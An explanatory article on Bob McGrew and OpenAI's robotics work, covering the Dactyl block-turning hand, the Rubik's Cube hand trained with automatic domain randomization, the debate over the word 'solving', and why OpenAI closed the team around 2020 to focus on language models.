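# Bob McGrew and OpenAI's robotics work: Dactyl, the Rubik's Cube hand and the team's end

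## How McGrew came to robotics, and what OpenAI's team was trying to do

Bob McGrew is a computer scientist who was chief research officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until late 2024. In his early years there, he helped direct its robotics team, which used computer simulation to train a human-like robot hand. The hand learned to turn a block in its fingers in 2018, with a system named Dactyl, and then to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019. OpenAI closed the team around 2020 to focus on language models. McGrew has since founded Arda, a factory-automation company.

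### From Palantir to OpenAI

McGrew came to robotics fairly late. As a doctoral student in Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, he worked on multiagent systems, in which several decision-makers affect one another. He then spent ten years at Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and businesses. Its co-founder Joe Lonsdale (2023) recalls in *Ep 66* of his podcast that he hired McGrew as the second engineer. McGrew built Palantir's first products for the intelligence agencies and later led engineering. Palantir grew from 10 employees to 1,500 over that decade, according to *Team update*, an OpenAI notice introducing new staff.

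He left in 2015 with the idea that robotics would be the first real business to come out of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In a January 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in Ochtarcus' *How To Build The AGI Future*, he said he then talked his way into a friend's nonprofit, where he never had a badge and the friend had to open the door for him. There he learned deep learning by teaching a robot to play checkers from camera images. By 2016 the robot could pick up the pieces and move them around the board, he said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a podcast interview of June 2025. Checkers is relatively easy for a robot because the pieces are rigid and alike and stand only on marked squares. In the same interview he said he had concluded that the technology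 was "really far away from any form of commercialization". In an interview of December 2024, which survives in machine translation as Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), he said that in 2015 he had thought robotics was about five years away, and that he had been completely wrong.

So he dropped the company and went to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. He wanted an education as much as a job. The lab was full of very smart people, and he could become an expert in deep learning there while working out what it was good for.

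Sources disagree about how long McGrew stayed at OpenAI. In his farewell note of September 2024, which appears in Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup*, he wrote of "the last eight years" but also of joining in January 2017, less than eight years earlier. He was probably counting from 2016, when, according to Lonsdale, he worked there part-time before going full-time in 2017.

Sources also disagree about his titles. According to Fiji One News, he started as a member of technical staff in 2017, became vice president of research in 2018 and later became chief research officer. Lonsdale still called him vice president in August 2023, so the last promotion probably came after that. He was chief research officer by 25 September 2024, when O'Brien (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* that he was leaving. The host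 of the December 2024 interview said he had been chief research officer for six and a half years, which cannot be right, though it roughly matches his whole time in research management. Wallstreetcn's headline wrongly calls him OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sequoia Capital's summary wrongly calls him its chief technology officer.

### What his leadership amounted to

McGrew helped steer the robotics work but did not head the team. The best evidence is the statement of contributions at the end of *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), which lists him among six people who "led aspects of this project and set research directions". The others are Marcin Andrychowicz, Matthias Plappert, Jonas Schneider, Peter Welinder and Wojciech Zaremba. The next line reads "Wojciech Zaremba led the team." Zaremba was a co-founder of OpenAI, and Lex Fridman Podcast's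 *Wojciech Zaremba* also introduces him as the former leader of its robotics efforts.

McGrew appears only in that line. Four of the six people listed there are also credited with hands-on work: Andrychowicz and Plappert for the training method, Schneider for the physical robot, and Welinder for the vision system. McGrew and Zaremba have no such credits, and neither is among the eight people credited with writing the paper. This is consistent with McGrew, by then vice president of research, being a manager who chose problems and set priorities, but it does not show which aspects he led or which decisions he made.

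He seems to have held no formal title in robotics. When OpenAI announced his arrival, it said only that he "focuses on robotics", and McGrew himself said in the Y Combinator interview, "I worked on a robotics project". The lack of a title means less at OpenAI than it would elsewhere, because technical staff shared the label "member of the technical staff". McGrew attributes the label to the co-founder Greg Brockman and says it was meant to keep researchers with doctorates from having higher status than the engineers who wrote the code.

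Author order doesn't show McGrew's role either, because both robotics papers list their authors alphabetically and are meant to be cited as the work of "OpenAI". McGrew has explained that the laboratory wanted to avoid a fight over who came first, since the first person listed gets the citation every time. The author lists do show that he was involved early. He was an author of the 2018 block-turning paper and of an earlier paper that year, which proposed the block task in simulation before anyone at OpenAI had done it on a real hand.

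### A demonstration, with no product in view

Before he joined OpenAI's robotics team, McGrew had looked for a robotics business and found none. He told Sequoia Capital in June 2025 that OpenAI pursued robotics as "a demonstration of the power of machine learning", not "for commercial motives", and that some of the work's ideas later went into large language models.

He had given the scientific reasoning a few months earlier, in the Y Combinator interview. He said that a system trained in complicated enough environments might generalize beyond the narrow domain in which it had learned. A second idea came from OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2, where training a neural network on huge amounts of experience had worked well. McGrew calls that the key idea for the hand, and the hand project used the Dota training software without modification.

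McGrew was recalling this years later, after he had watched language models succeed, and that may have coloured his emphasis. The papers of the time also describe a more practical ambition. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) wrote that their ultimate goal was to build robots that could handle arbitrary objects in the real world, and they added cameras to the system because motion-capture markers are feasible only in a laboratory. But the papers mention no product or customer, which is consistent with McGrew's account, and a hand that turns a block on command has no obvious buyer.

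### Why a hand is hard to control

Both projects used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered robotic hand with a roughly human shape. It has 24 degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend or swivel, and is moved by 20 pairs of tendons. There are fewer tendon pairs than joints because the last two joints of each finger, except the thumb, move together. The hand had been on sale since 2005 but was not widely adopted, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of controlling such a complex hand.

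To program such a hand directly, an engineer has to work out in advance how every finger should move and how the object will respond. This requires exact models of both the hand and the object. The robot then typically carries out the plan without checking the result as it goes, so a small error in the model can make it drop the object. Sensors help correct mistakes, but the controller still needs a reasonable model, and a good one is hard to get for a hand with many joints and fewer tendons.

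The OpenAI team instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn more reward. Training produces a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot sences into its next movement. About 12 times a second, the policy in the 2018 system received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the block's target orientation. It then chose how far to move each joint from its current angle, picking one of 11 settings. With 20 independently driven movements, there were 11²⁰ possible commands at every step, or about 670 billion billion.

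The reward was simple by comparison. At each step *t* it was

*r*ₜ = *d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁

where *d*ₜ is the angle between the block's orientation and the target orientation before the movement, and *d*ₜ₊₁ the angle after it. Turning the block closer to the target earned a positive reward and turning it away a negative one. Because the terms cancel when they are added up, rocking the block back and forth gained nothing. Reaching the target brought a bonus of 5 and dropping the block a penalty of 20, so one drop wiped out the bonus from four successes. Nothing in the formula specifies a grip or a finger, and the team used no recordings of human hands.

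Deep reinforcement learning works by trial and error and needs millions of samples, but physical trials are slow and expensive. Other groups had trained directly on real hands, but with so little data their robots could learn only simple policies and limited behaviour. Hardware also wears out. Akkaya and colleagues describe parts that broke over time, and changes that made the hand's wrist tendon last more than three times as long as usual. A simulator avoids these problems, and the 2018 set-up produced about two years of simulated experience every hour.

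A simulated hand, however, differs somewhat from the real one. The 2018 simulator applied force directly to the joints, whereas the real hand pulls on tendons, and it treated every contact as one between rigid bodies, although real surfaces give a little. When the team later sent the same series of commands to the real hand and to that simulation, the joints ended up in visibly different positions. Training makes such errors worse, because a policy trained in one simulator comes to depend on whatever works there, including things that aren't true of any real hand. The problem of getting a policy trained only in simulation to work on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer.

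One response was to leave out whatever the team could not simulate well. The Shadow hand's fingertip sensors, for example, detect touch by measuring the pressure of fluid in small balloons, but their readings also change with air pressure and temperature. The team judged this too hard to model, so the policy turned the block without using the touch sensors.

### Training in many slightly wrong worlds

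Leaving things out could not fix the simulation's physics, so the team turned to domain randomization, which other researchers, some of them at OpenAI, had already tried on simpler problems. The method trains a policy in many imperfect simulations rather than one perfect one, varying the physics and appearance at random, in the hope that reality falls within the range the policy can handle.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match it as well as they could. They then varied the physical quantities, many of them around these measured values, drawing new ones at the start of every practice run and holding them fixed until it ended:

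| Quantity | Random variation in the 2018 training |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | multiplied by 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Masses of the object and the parts of the hand | multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Damping (resistance to motion) in the joints | multiplied by 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Strength of the motors' response | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Limits of joint movement | shifted by a normally distributed amount, N(0, 0.15) radians |
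| Gravity, in each direction | shifted by a normally distributed amount, N(0, 0.4) m/s² |

If a real block weighed 80 grams, the policy might train with a 40-gram block in one run and a 120-gram block in the next, on surfaces up to 30 per cent more slippery or more grippy than the team had estimated. The block's size is easy to measure with a ruler, so it varies by only 5 per cent either way, while the damping inside a tendon-driven joint is hard to measure and varies tenfold.

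The team also added problems that real equipment has, such as noisy measurements, delayed commands, slack in the motors and tracking markers that froze briefly. They applied small random pushes to the object to stand in for effects that nobody had modelled. For the separate network that located the block from camera images, they varied the lighting, materials and camera positions.

With randomization, a policy that cannot tell whether it is holding a 40-gram block or a 120-gram one has to settle for movements that are tolerable with either. The team therefore gave the policy a memory, using a type of recurrent network called an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. The mass and friction stay the same throughout a run, so the policy can use its first few movements to infer how heavy the block is or how fast the index finger responds, and adjust later movements to suit.

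Akkaya and colleagues tested whether this happens, using their 2019 policies. They trained a small additional network to predict, from the contents of the policy's memory alone, whether the cube in that run was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of a run, but within about five seconds of handling they were right more than 80 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained the policy to record size. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent, presumably because weight matters less than size for turning a face of the cube.

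In another test, they ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube repeatedly to bring a new face to the top. The average time per flip eventually fell to about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory partway through, the time jumped and then fell again, which is consistent with the policy relearning its surroundings. The jump was smaller than the delay at the start. The researchers attribute this to the cube already sitting well in the hand by then. By their account, awkward starting positions caused part of the early slowness, and the rest came from what the policy had yet to learn.

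## How the hand learned to turn a block and then a Rubik's Cube, 2018–2019

OpenAI's robotics team wanted to solve a Rubik's Cube almost from the start. It set that goal in May 2017 and reached it in simulation by July, according to the announcement Akkaya and colleagues published with their paper. Solving the cube with a physical hand took more than two years longer, and in July 2018 the real hand could still turn only a solid block.

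### Turning the block

In the 2018 experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues placed a block on the hand's palm and gave the policy a target orientation. When the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the policy got a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations in a row.

At each control step, three cameras photographed the block from different sides. A convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, used the three pictures to estimate the block's position and orientation. Meanwhile, a motion-capture system located markers on the five fingertips. The policy received 22 numbers: 15 for the fingertips, three for the block's position and four for the rotation still to make. It combined these with its LSTM memory of earlier steps and chose an angle change for each of the 20 driven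 movements. A conventional controller, running about a thousand times a second, then moved the joints towards the resulting angles until the policy's next decision, a twelfth of a second later.

The 22 numbers did not include the block's current orientation. The team had left it out by accident and found that this made little difference, because the remaining rotation carries much the same information. A second version replaced the cameras with motion-capture markers on the block. Both versions used markers on the fingertips, so even the camera version could not have worked outside the laboratory.

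While the policy learned from the reward described earlier, a second network predicted how much reward would follow from each situation. The training algorithm used these predictions to estimate whether an action had turned out better or worse than expected. The real robot did not need the second network, so the team could give that network exact joint angles and speeds from the simulator that the hand's sensors could not supply reliably.

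Rapid, the training software borrowed from the Dota project, spread the work over 384 machines with 16 processor cores each. These machines downloaded the latest policy, ran it in randomly varied simulations and sent the results to one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), which used them to update the policy.

In simulation the policy reached the limit of 50 rotations in at least half its trials. On the real hand, the median over ten trials was 13. The team also trained or tested the policy with one thing changed at a time:

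| Version tested on the real hand | Median rotations in a row |
|---|---|
| Full randomization, markers on the block | 13 |
| No measurement noise in training | 8.5 |
| No randomized physics | 2 |
| No simulated delays, motor slack or other extra effects | 2 |
| No randomization at all | 0 |
| Policy without memory | 3.5 |
| Full randomization, cameras instead of markers | 11.5 |
| Cameras, no measurement noise in training | 3.5 |
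| Markers, with the wrist's up-and-down joint locked | 28.5 |
| Markers, eight-sided prism instead of a block | 5 |

Ten trials is a small sample, and the results varied a lot. With full randomization and markers, the hand made 50 rotations in one trial and only one in another, so the gap between 13 and 11.5 is very weak evidence of a real difference. The drop from 13 to 0 or 2 without randomization is much stronger evidence. The team tested the versions with and without randomization on the same robot in the same period, alternating between them in case the hardware changed. The comparison with the policy without memory is weaker because the team tested that policy at a different time, and repairs between tests often altered the robot.

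Randomization made training far slower. Learning the task without it took about three years of simulated experience, or an hour and a half of real time. Reaching the same performance with full randomization took about 100 simulated years, or 50 hours.

The policy learned several grasps that people use without being taught them, and it learned to pivot the block between two fingers. For delicate grips it tended to use the little finger, probably because that finger has an extra joint on the Shadow hand. It most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist down, which is why locking that joint helped so much. It also sometimes failed when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include. The team also tried a sphere but never got more than a few rotations in a row.

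### What the cube added

Unlike a block, which is a single rigid object, a Rubik's Cube has 26 visible pieces that press and rub against each other. If one face is slightly out of line, the faces next to it can jam. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube*, Matthias Plappert of OpenAI's robotics team said the task attracted the team because it "really requires human-level dexterity".

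A standard program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the sequence of moves, and the neural networks had to sense the cube and carry out the moves. Akkaya and colleagues simplified the movements by having the hand turn only the top face, since the others were much harder to turn. To turn another face, the hand first flipped the whole cube to bring that face to the top, so every solution became a series of flips and quarter-turns.

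The team's simulated cube had 66 ways to move, enough to represent positions partway through a turn. The pieces jammed too easily when their edges were perfectly sharp, so the team bevelled the edges by about 1.4 millimetres, much as manufacturers round the edges of real cubes. The team made only a rough attempt to match a real cube's friction and stiffness, and relied on randomization for the rest.

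Detecting the cube's state proved harder than simulating it. A plain centre sticker looks the same after every quarter-turn, so one photograph cannot show how far its face has turned, and the palm and fingers hide much of the cube. For most experiments, the team used a commercial "smart" cube, the Giiker, rebuilt with sensors that measured each face's angle to within about 5 degrees, while cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation. For the others, it used an ordinary cube with a corner cut from each centre sticker and relied on cameras to track everything except the fingertips.

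Randomization mattered as much for vision as for controlling the fingers. A vision network trained without it misjudged the angle of the top face by about 9 degrees in simulated images and 85 degrees in real ones. A network trained with randomization was off by about 16 degrees in real images.

### Letting the ranges grow by themselves

In 2018 the team had chosen the simulator's randomization ranges by hand, over months of testing policies on the robot and adjusting. When it put the 2018 policy back on the hand in 2019, the median fell from 13 rotations to 2. The hand and the simulator had both changed since 2018, which the researchers presume caused the drop. They also trained a new policy on the updated simulator with the old ranges. It averaged 42.5 rotations in simulation but had a median of 1 on the real hand.

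Automatic domain randomization, or ADR, replaces the hand-chosen ranges with ranges that change during training. The size of the cube shows how it works. At first every simulated cube is 57 millimetres wide, so the range has no width at all. From then on the software repeats the same test:

1. It fixes the cube's size at one end of the current range, say the largest size allowed, and draws friction, gravity and everything else at random from their own ranges.
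2. It runs the policy, counts the goals achieved and stores the count as a score for that end of the range.
3. Once it has enough scores, it takes their average, *p̄*, and compares it with a low threshold, *t*_L, and a high one, *t*_H.
4. If *p̄* ≥ *t*_H, it moves that end of the range outward by a fixed step. If *p̄* ≤ *t*_L, it moves it inward. Otherwise it leaves it alone. Then it clears the scores and starts again.

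Suppose the range of cube sizes has grown to 55–59 millimetres and the step is 1 millimetre. If the policy does well with 59-millimetre cubes, the range becomes 55–60. If it does badly, the range shrinks to 55–58. The lower end has its own scores and moves separately. Testing at the ends matters because an average over the whole range could hide failures with the largest cubes. In the remaining runs, the software draws the size from anywhere in the range for ordinary training.

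By the end of training the cubes ran from 49 to 66 millimetres, roughly 15 per cent either way, where the 2018 system had allowed the block 5 per cent. Simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. (On Earth it is about 9.8.)

To measure how broad the training had become, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the widths of all *d* ranges:

*H* = (1/*d*) Σ log(*φ*ᵢᴴ − *φ*ᵢᴸ)

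where *φ*ᵢᴴ and *φ*ᵢᴸ are the upper and lower ends of range *i*. A higher *H* means more varied simulations. They then tested policies on the old block task, where they already had results to beat:

| Training | *H* | Mean rotations in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 13.8 days | −0.348 (at most) | 42.5 | 1 |
| ADR, 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| ADR, 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 2 |
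| ADR, 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longest and largest run | 0.393 | 46.7 | 42 |

The two policies trained for 13.8 days are the fairest comparison because they had the same network, settings and computing power. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the ADR policy achieved 11.5 rotations and the other achieved 1. The last row is less clear evidence for ADR because that policy also had more computing power and trained for much longer.

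Widening the ranges gradually also helped. Policies trained from scratch with wide, fixed ranges learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges started narrow, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning.

The cube policy trained for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 worker machines with 32 processor cores each, and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That is the same order of magnitude as the 40,000 years behind OpenAI Five, the Dota system. Restarting after each design change would have wasted weeks or months, so the team trained each redesigned network to imitate the old one, then continued training from there.

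### How often it worked

In the main test, the hand started with a solved cube and carried out a fixed, randomly chosen scramble. Scrambling is as hard for the fingers as solving, and easier for the experimenters to set up correctly. The sequence had 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips, for a total of 43 steps. The test was demanding because no position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter-turns to solve, and almost all need fewer. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent 128 seconds on one step.

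| Policy | How it sensed the faces | Mean steps completed | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Best ADR policy, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Best ADR policy, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

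OpenAI publicized success rates of 60 per cent for a moderate scramble and 20 per cent for the hardest, both using the cube with sensors inside. These rates are rough. The 20 per cent figure comes from two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

The team then looked for signs that the policy was adjusting to the real hand as it worked. The tests described earlier, in which researchers wiped the policy's memory or read the cube's size from that memory, had already suggested this. In another simulated test, they disabled a randomly chosen joint after the tenth flip. Failures jumped, then became rarer over the following flips as the policy adapted to losing the joint. It never did quite as well as a policy that had worked with a disabled joint from the start, and neither did as well as a policy using an undamaged hand.

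Broader training seemed to strengthen this ability. When the researchers ran the size-reading test on block policies, the predictions were right 68 per cent of the time for the policy with the narrowest ADR training and 83 per cent for one with much broader training.

The demonstrations on the physical hand were less rigorous. The team put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked it with a toy giraffe. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reported that the hand solved the cube under such conditions. The paper claims only that the hand could still perform several turns and flips, and gives no success rates.

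### The argument over "solving"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-founder of a robotics company, soon called OpenAI's announcement misleading. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, summarized the complaints: a ready-made algorithm had solved the puzzle, the success rate was low, the skill did not extend to other objects, and OpenAI had modified both the hand and the cube. Marcus called the work itself impressive and suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

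OpenAI had disclosed the solver. The paper says that the difficulty lay in sensing and control, and the announcement names Kociemba's algorithm and gives both success rates. But the announcement opens by saying that OpenAI had trained neural networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube", and many people took that literally. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* quotes a Washington Post headline saying the hand had learned "on its Own – Just Like A Human". Even Wiltz's article, which set out to explain the dispute, wrongly says that OpenAI taught an AI the rules and methods of solving a cube.

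Marcus had a stronger case about the sensors. The announcement gives the 60 and 20 per cent figures without saying which cube was used. It lists the sensor cube among prototypes leading to a regular one, and a footnote says the only modification was the cut in the centre stickers. A reader would reasonably conclude that the hand achieved those rates with a nearly ordinary cube. The paper's results table clearly distinguishes the two cubes, but far fewer people read the paper.

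Zaremba replied that the team had weaker results without the sensors and blamed the vision system, which he thought the team could improve. When Marcus said that the success rate for a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." On the published evidence Marcus was right, since the hand completed none of its ten full-scramble trials without sensors. Ten failures do not rule out success, and Zaremba may have had other attempts in mind, but Wiltz quotes no figure from him.

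The exchange got rather bad-tempered. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called the research interesting but objected to spreading it through "weapons-grade press releases".

Researchers disagreed on the more important question of whether the method would lead to general-purpose robots. Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that few rigid objects are more complicated than a Rubik's Cube, and that the method was "the approach to widespread adoption of robotics". Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, saw isolated tasks that had some parts in common and each took a huge amount of engineering. He also doubted that anyone could simulate the real world's full variety, since even cleaning a floor involves different mops, spills and surfaces. Leslie Kaelbling of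 MIT, who had been amazed that the 2018 system worked at all, pointed out that a person who learns to whip something with a spoon does not have to learn motor control again.

OpenAI's results mostly support Berenson. The block policy needed further training for a prism, the team failed with a sphere, and a policy that had worked the year before stopped working after a change of equipment. ADR removed much of the manual tuning, but the cube still needed its own simulated model and vision system, and months of training, none of which taught the hand to do anything else.

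The method remained in use after the argument ended. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning in simulation as the main method for turning objects in a robot's hand, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes turning a cube as the standard test of a new method. Transfer from simulation to real hands remains difficult when a task depends on touch and force, according to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026). *FINGR* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot hand that completed 99 per cent of 300 attempted turns and solved all ten scrambled cubes it was given. However, these were smaller 2×2×2 cubes with tracking markers, the robot could set them down to change its grip, and it had learned from human demonstrations.

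## Why OpenAI closed the robotics team around 2020

OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020, a year after announcing the Rubik's Cube result, but the news did not come out until 3 June 2021, when *What could make AI conscious?* appeared as an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent. The podcast is made by Weights & Biases, a software company that had long worked with the robotics team. When the host, Lukas Biewald, asked Zaremba why he chose to work on robotics, Zaremba replied that he had disbanded the team.

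Zaremba gave no month, only "as of recently". An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had decided "last October" to stop robotics research and move the team to other projects. Other reports kept Zaremba's looser wording. On 20 July 2021, Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, wrote that OpenAI had "recently disbanded" the team, which helps explain why people often date the closure to 2021. *Bye Bye Bots*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the right month but wrongly credits it to Zaremba. OpenAI made the decision in October 2020, but the team may have taken longer to wind down its work.

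### Betting on language models

McGrew gave his explanation four years later, in Unsupervised Learning's *Former Chief Research Officer of OpenAI Bob McGrew* (2024), the podcast interview that Wallstreetcn translated. Asked for a little-known decision that had changed OpenAI's direction, he chose doubling down on language models. He said OpenAI had started by trying many approaches to see which worked, then closed more exploratory projects, including the robotics and games teams, to concentrate on language and other generative models. The company had to reorganize, and people had to change what they worked on. He called the choice critical, but also controversial and very painful.

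He did not say when OpenAI made this choice or who made the final decision. Zaremba described closing robotics as a hard decision that he made himself. McGrew was vice president of research by then and presumably had a say, but neither man described McGrew's part in it.

McGrew told Y Combinator that OpenAI's two big early projects were the robotic hand and the Dota 2 player, while a researcher named Alec Radford was experimenting with language. Radford trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to guess the next word. According to McGrew, nobody thought this would work, and Radford had to persevere for years before it became GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

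McGrew says the confidence behind the later switch came from OpenAI's work on Dota 2, a game so complicated that, as Zaremba put it, any progress would be "undeniable". At first the team did not know how to approach it. People said the reinforcement learning of the day had no chance, and the team looked at several kinds of methods, including evolutionary ones, which keep the best of many random variations. Zaremba was surprised that existing methods worked extremely well once the team ran them on a large enough scale. In The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), Greg Brockman says that the first Dota program trained on 16 processor cores, and that each week the team doubled the cores and the program got twice as good. He does not say how he measured "twice as good", so this is more an impression than a result, but it shows that people at OpenAI came away from the project believing they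 could improve a system a great deal just by giving it more computing power.

Language models also improve with scale, though each improvement costs more than the last. In the Sequoia Capital interview, McGrew said that a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Written as a formula, that is

intelligence ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*

where *C* is the computing power and *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying *C* by ten adds the same amount, *b*, however large *C* already is. In the December 2024 interview, McGrew said that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took about 100 times as much effective computing power, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, and that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took another 100 times. Together that is a factor of 10,000.

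A laboratory that wants to keep moving up such a curve cannot divide its computers among many projects for long, and the cube policy alone had occupied 64 GPUs for months. McGrew did not make this argument about robotics himself, but it fits his account. OpenAI has since made a similar choice. According to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, it abandoned video generation because it believed its core language models were the right bet.

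GPT-3 probably made the decision easier. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that he sat in a room in 2020 with Radford, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, looking at the newly trained model before its release. "We know something epochal has happened," he said. He recalled that the plan from there was "fairly obvious," and the plan he described did not include robots. OpenAI would scale up pre-training to reach GPT-4, add images and other kinds of input until a model could use a computer, and experiment with giving models more computing time to work out an answer.

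He said this in 2025, after OpenAI had done all of it, and plans tend to look more obvious afterwards. Zaremba's June 2021 interview is better evidence because it predates ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI had started "all sorts of projects" without knowing exactly what it wanted to build, and had focused more as this became clearer.

Money may also have played a part. VentureBeat suggested that OpenAI was responding to commercial pressure, since robotics is expensive and richer companies had already failed at it. Honda had retired its Asimo robot, and Rethink Robotics had shut down after failing to find a buyer. More than 300 apps were already using GPT-3, and Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, had licensed it. McGrew has said that the need for money drove OpenAI's other big changes, such as becoming a for-profit company, but neither he nor Zaremba gives money as a reason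 for closing the robotics team.

### The data that robots lacked

Zaremba gave Biewald a more technical explanation. OpenAI's learning methods worked extremely well where there was plenty of data, he said, but robotics did not have enough. When the team started, it expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that it generated itself. By 2021 he thought that pre-training was a much more efficient way to begin. By learning to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, GPT-3 had learned enough to handle many tasks straight away. Zaremba said that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points", which other techniques could then build on. Nobody had recorded hand movements on anything like the scale of the text available online.

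He saw two ways around the problem. Someone might find a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or researchers might build video models as powerful as the text models of the time. He thought a model that really understood video would be much easier to train to handle objects. But video needs far more computing power than text. A word conveys a lot in a few bits, while a single image 300 pixels square has 90,000 pixels, and detecting motion takes several images. Such a model would probably also be huge, and so hard to run in real time. Zaremba preferred fields with only one or two unsolved problems, and robotics had several.

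OpenAI's spokesperson gave VentureBeat a related reason, which was that the company was making faster progress with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In an early example Zaremba mentioned, people judged whether a summary of a text was good or bad. OpenAI still believed in reinforcement learning but was now applying it to language.

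Zaremba said of the robotics team, "I actually quite strongly believe in the approach that robotics took." He thought OpenAI would have carried on if it had been a robotics company. He was proud of the work and did not regret it.

Yet when Biewald asked how he would build a robotics company now, Zaremba said he would look for a big market where the movements were not too complicated, hire many people to operate robots, record a million movements and train a model on them. (The transcript has "parallel operation", probably a mishearing of "teleoperation", or remote control.) This is supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of the right answer. Zaremba said that people excited by reinforcement learning almost shied away from supervised learning, and that he kept being surprised by how much it could do. OpenAI's hand had learned without any recordings of people, but he now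 wanted to use human examples.

### Whether more simulation would have helped

McGrew's and Zaremba's explanations are compatible. The lack of data made robotics a slow route to general AI. OpenAI wanted to concentrate its efforts, so it would no longer fund slow routes. Zaremba more or less said this when he remarked that a robotics company would have continued.

A shortage of data alone cannot explain the whole reorganization, because OpenAI also closed its games team, and a game-playing program can generate as much practice data as it needs by playing. McGrew's account explains both closures. Zaremba's does too, but only if the missing data was the kind that teaches a model about many things at once, which a single video game does not provide.

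The robot hand had the same problem, because the cube policy's practice, about 13,000 years of it in simulation, all concerned one hand and one cube. OpenAI could generate as much simulated data as its computers allowed, although *Bye Bye Bots* concluded that even a fleet of robots could not generate enough data. But varying the friction, size and gravity in the simulation only produced more versions of the same task. A large body of text, by contrast, contains recipes, legal arguments, computer programs and much else, and a model has to learn something about all of them to predict the next word.

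To get anything like that variety from simulation, the team would have had to model many more objects and invent tasks and rewards for them. The cube alone had taken more than two years, and the hand still usually failed to solve a fully scrambled one. A much larger effort might have worked, but in 2020 it would have been risky, and language models were already improving quickly.

At least one critic doubted that a robot needed so much data. In a comment under Oitzman's article, someone signing as Oliver Brock linked to videos of a robot that he said achieved similar in-hand manipulation "without learning, without data". If so, there was a less expensive way to turn a cube than OpenAI's. But OpenAI was mainly interested in the learning method, so a hand that worked without learning would have been of little use to it.

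Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told Bill Gates, "We started robots too early," as quoted in MSPowerUser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*, and added that the work was "hard for the wrong reasons". He may have meant the team's trouble with its hardware. He also said that OpenAI had always planned to return to robotics, which it later did, but the company's 2021 statement mentions no such plan.

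### What the robotics work passed on

McGrew told Y Combinator which robotics ideas went into large language models, though he did not specify them when he later spoke to Sequoia Capital. Once GPT-1 seemed successful, he said, OpenAI brought in ideas from Dota and the robot hand: training on a larger and larger scale, using very diverse data, and looking for generalization. He said this combination led to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

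The emphasis on scale came from Dota, so the hand project more likely contributed the emphasis on diversity, which domain randomization depends on. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, after the block experiments, so they could have influenced it. The evidence that ADR's wider ranges made the real hand work better came eight months later, in the cube paper, too late to shape GPT-2.

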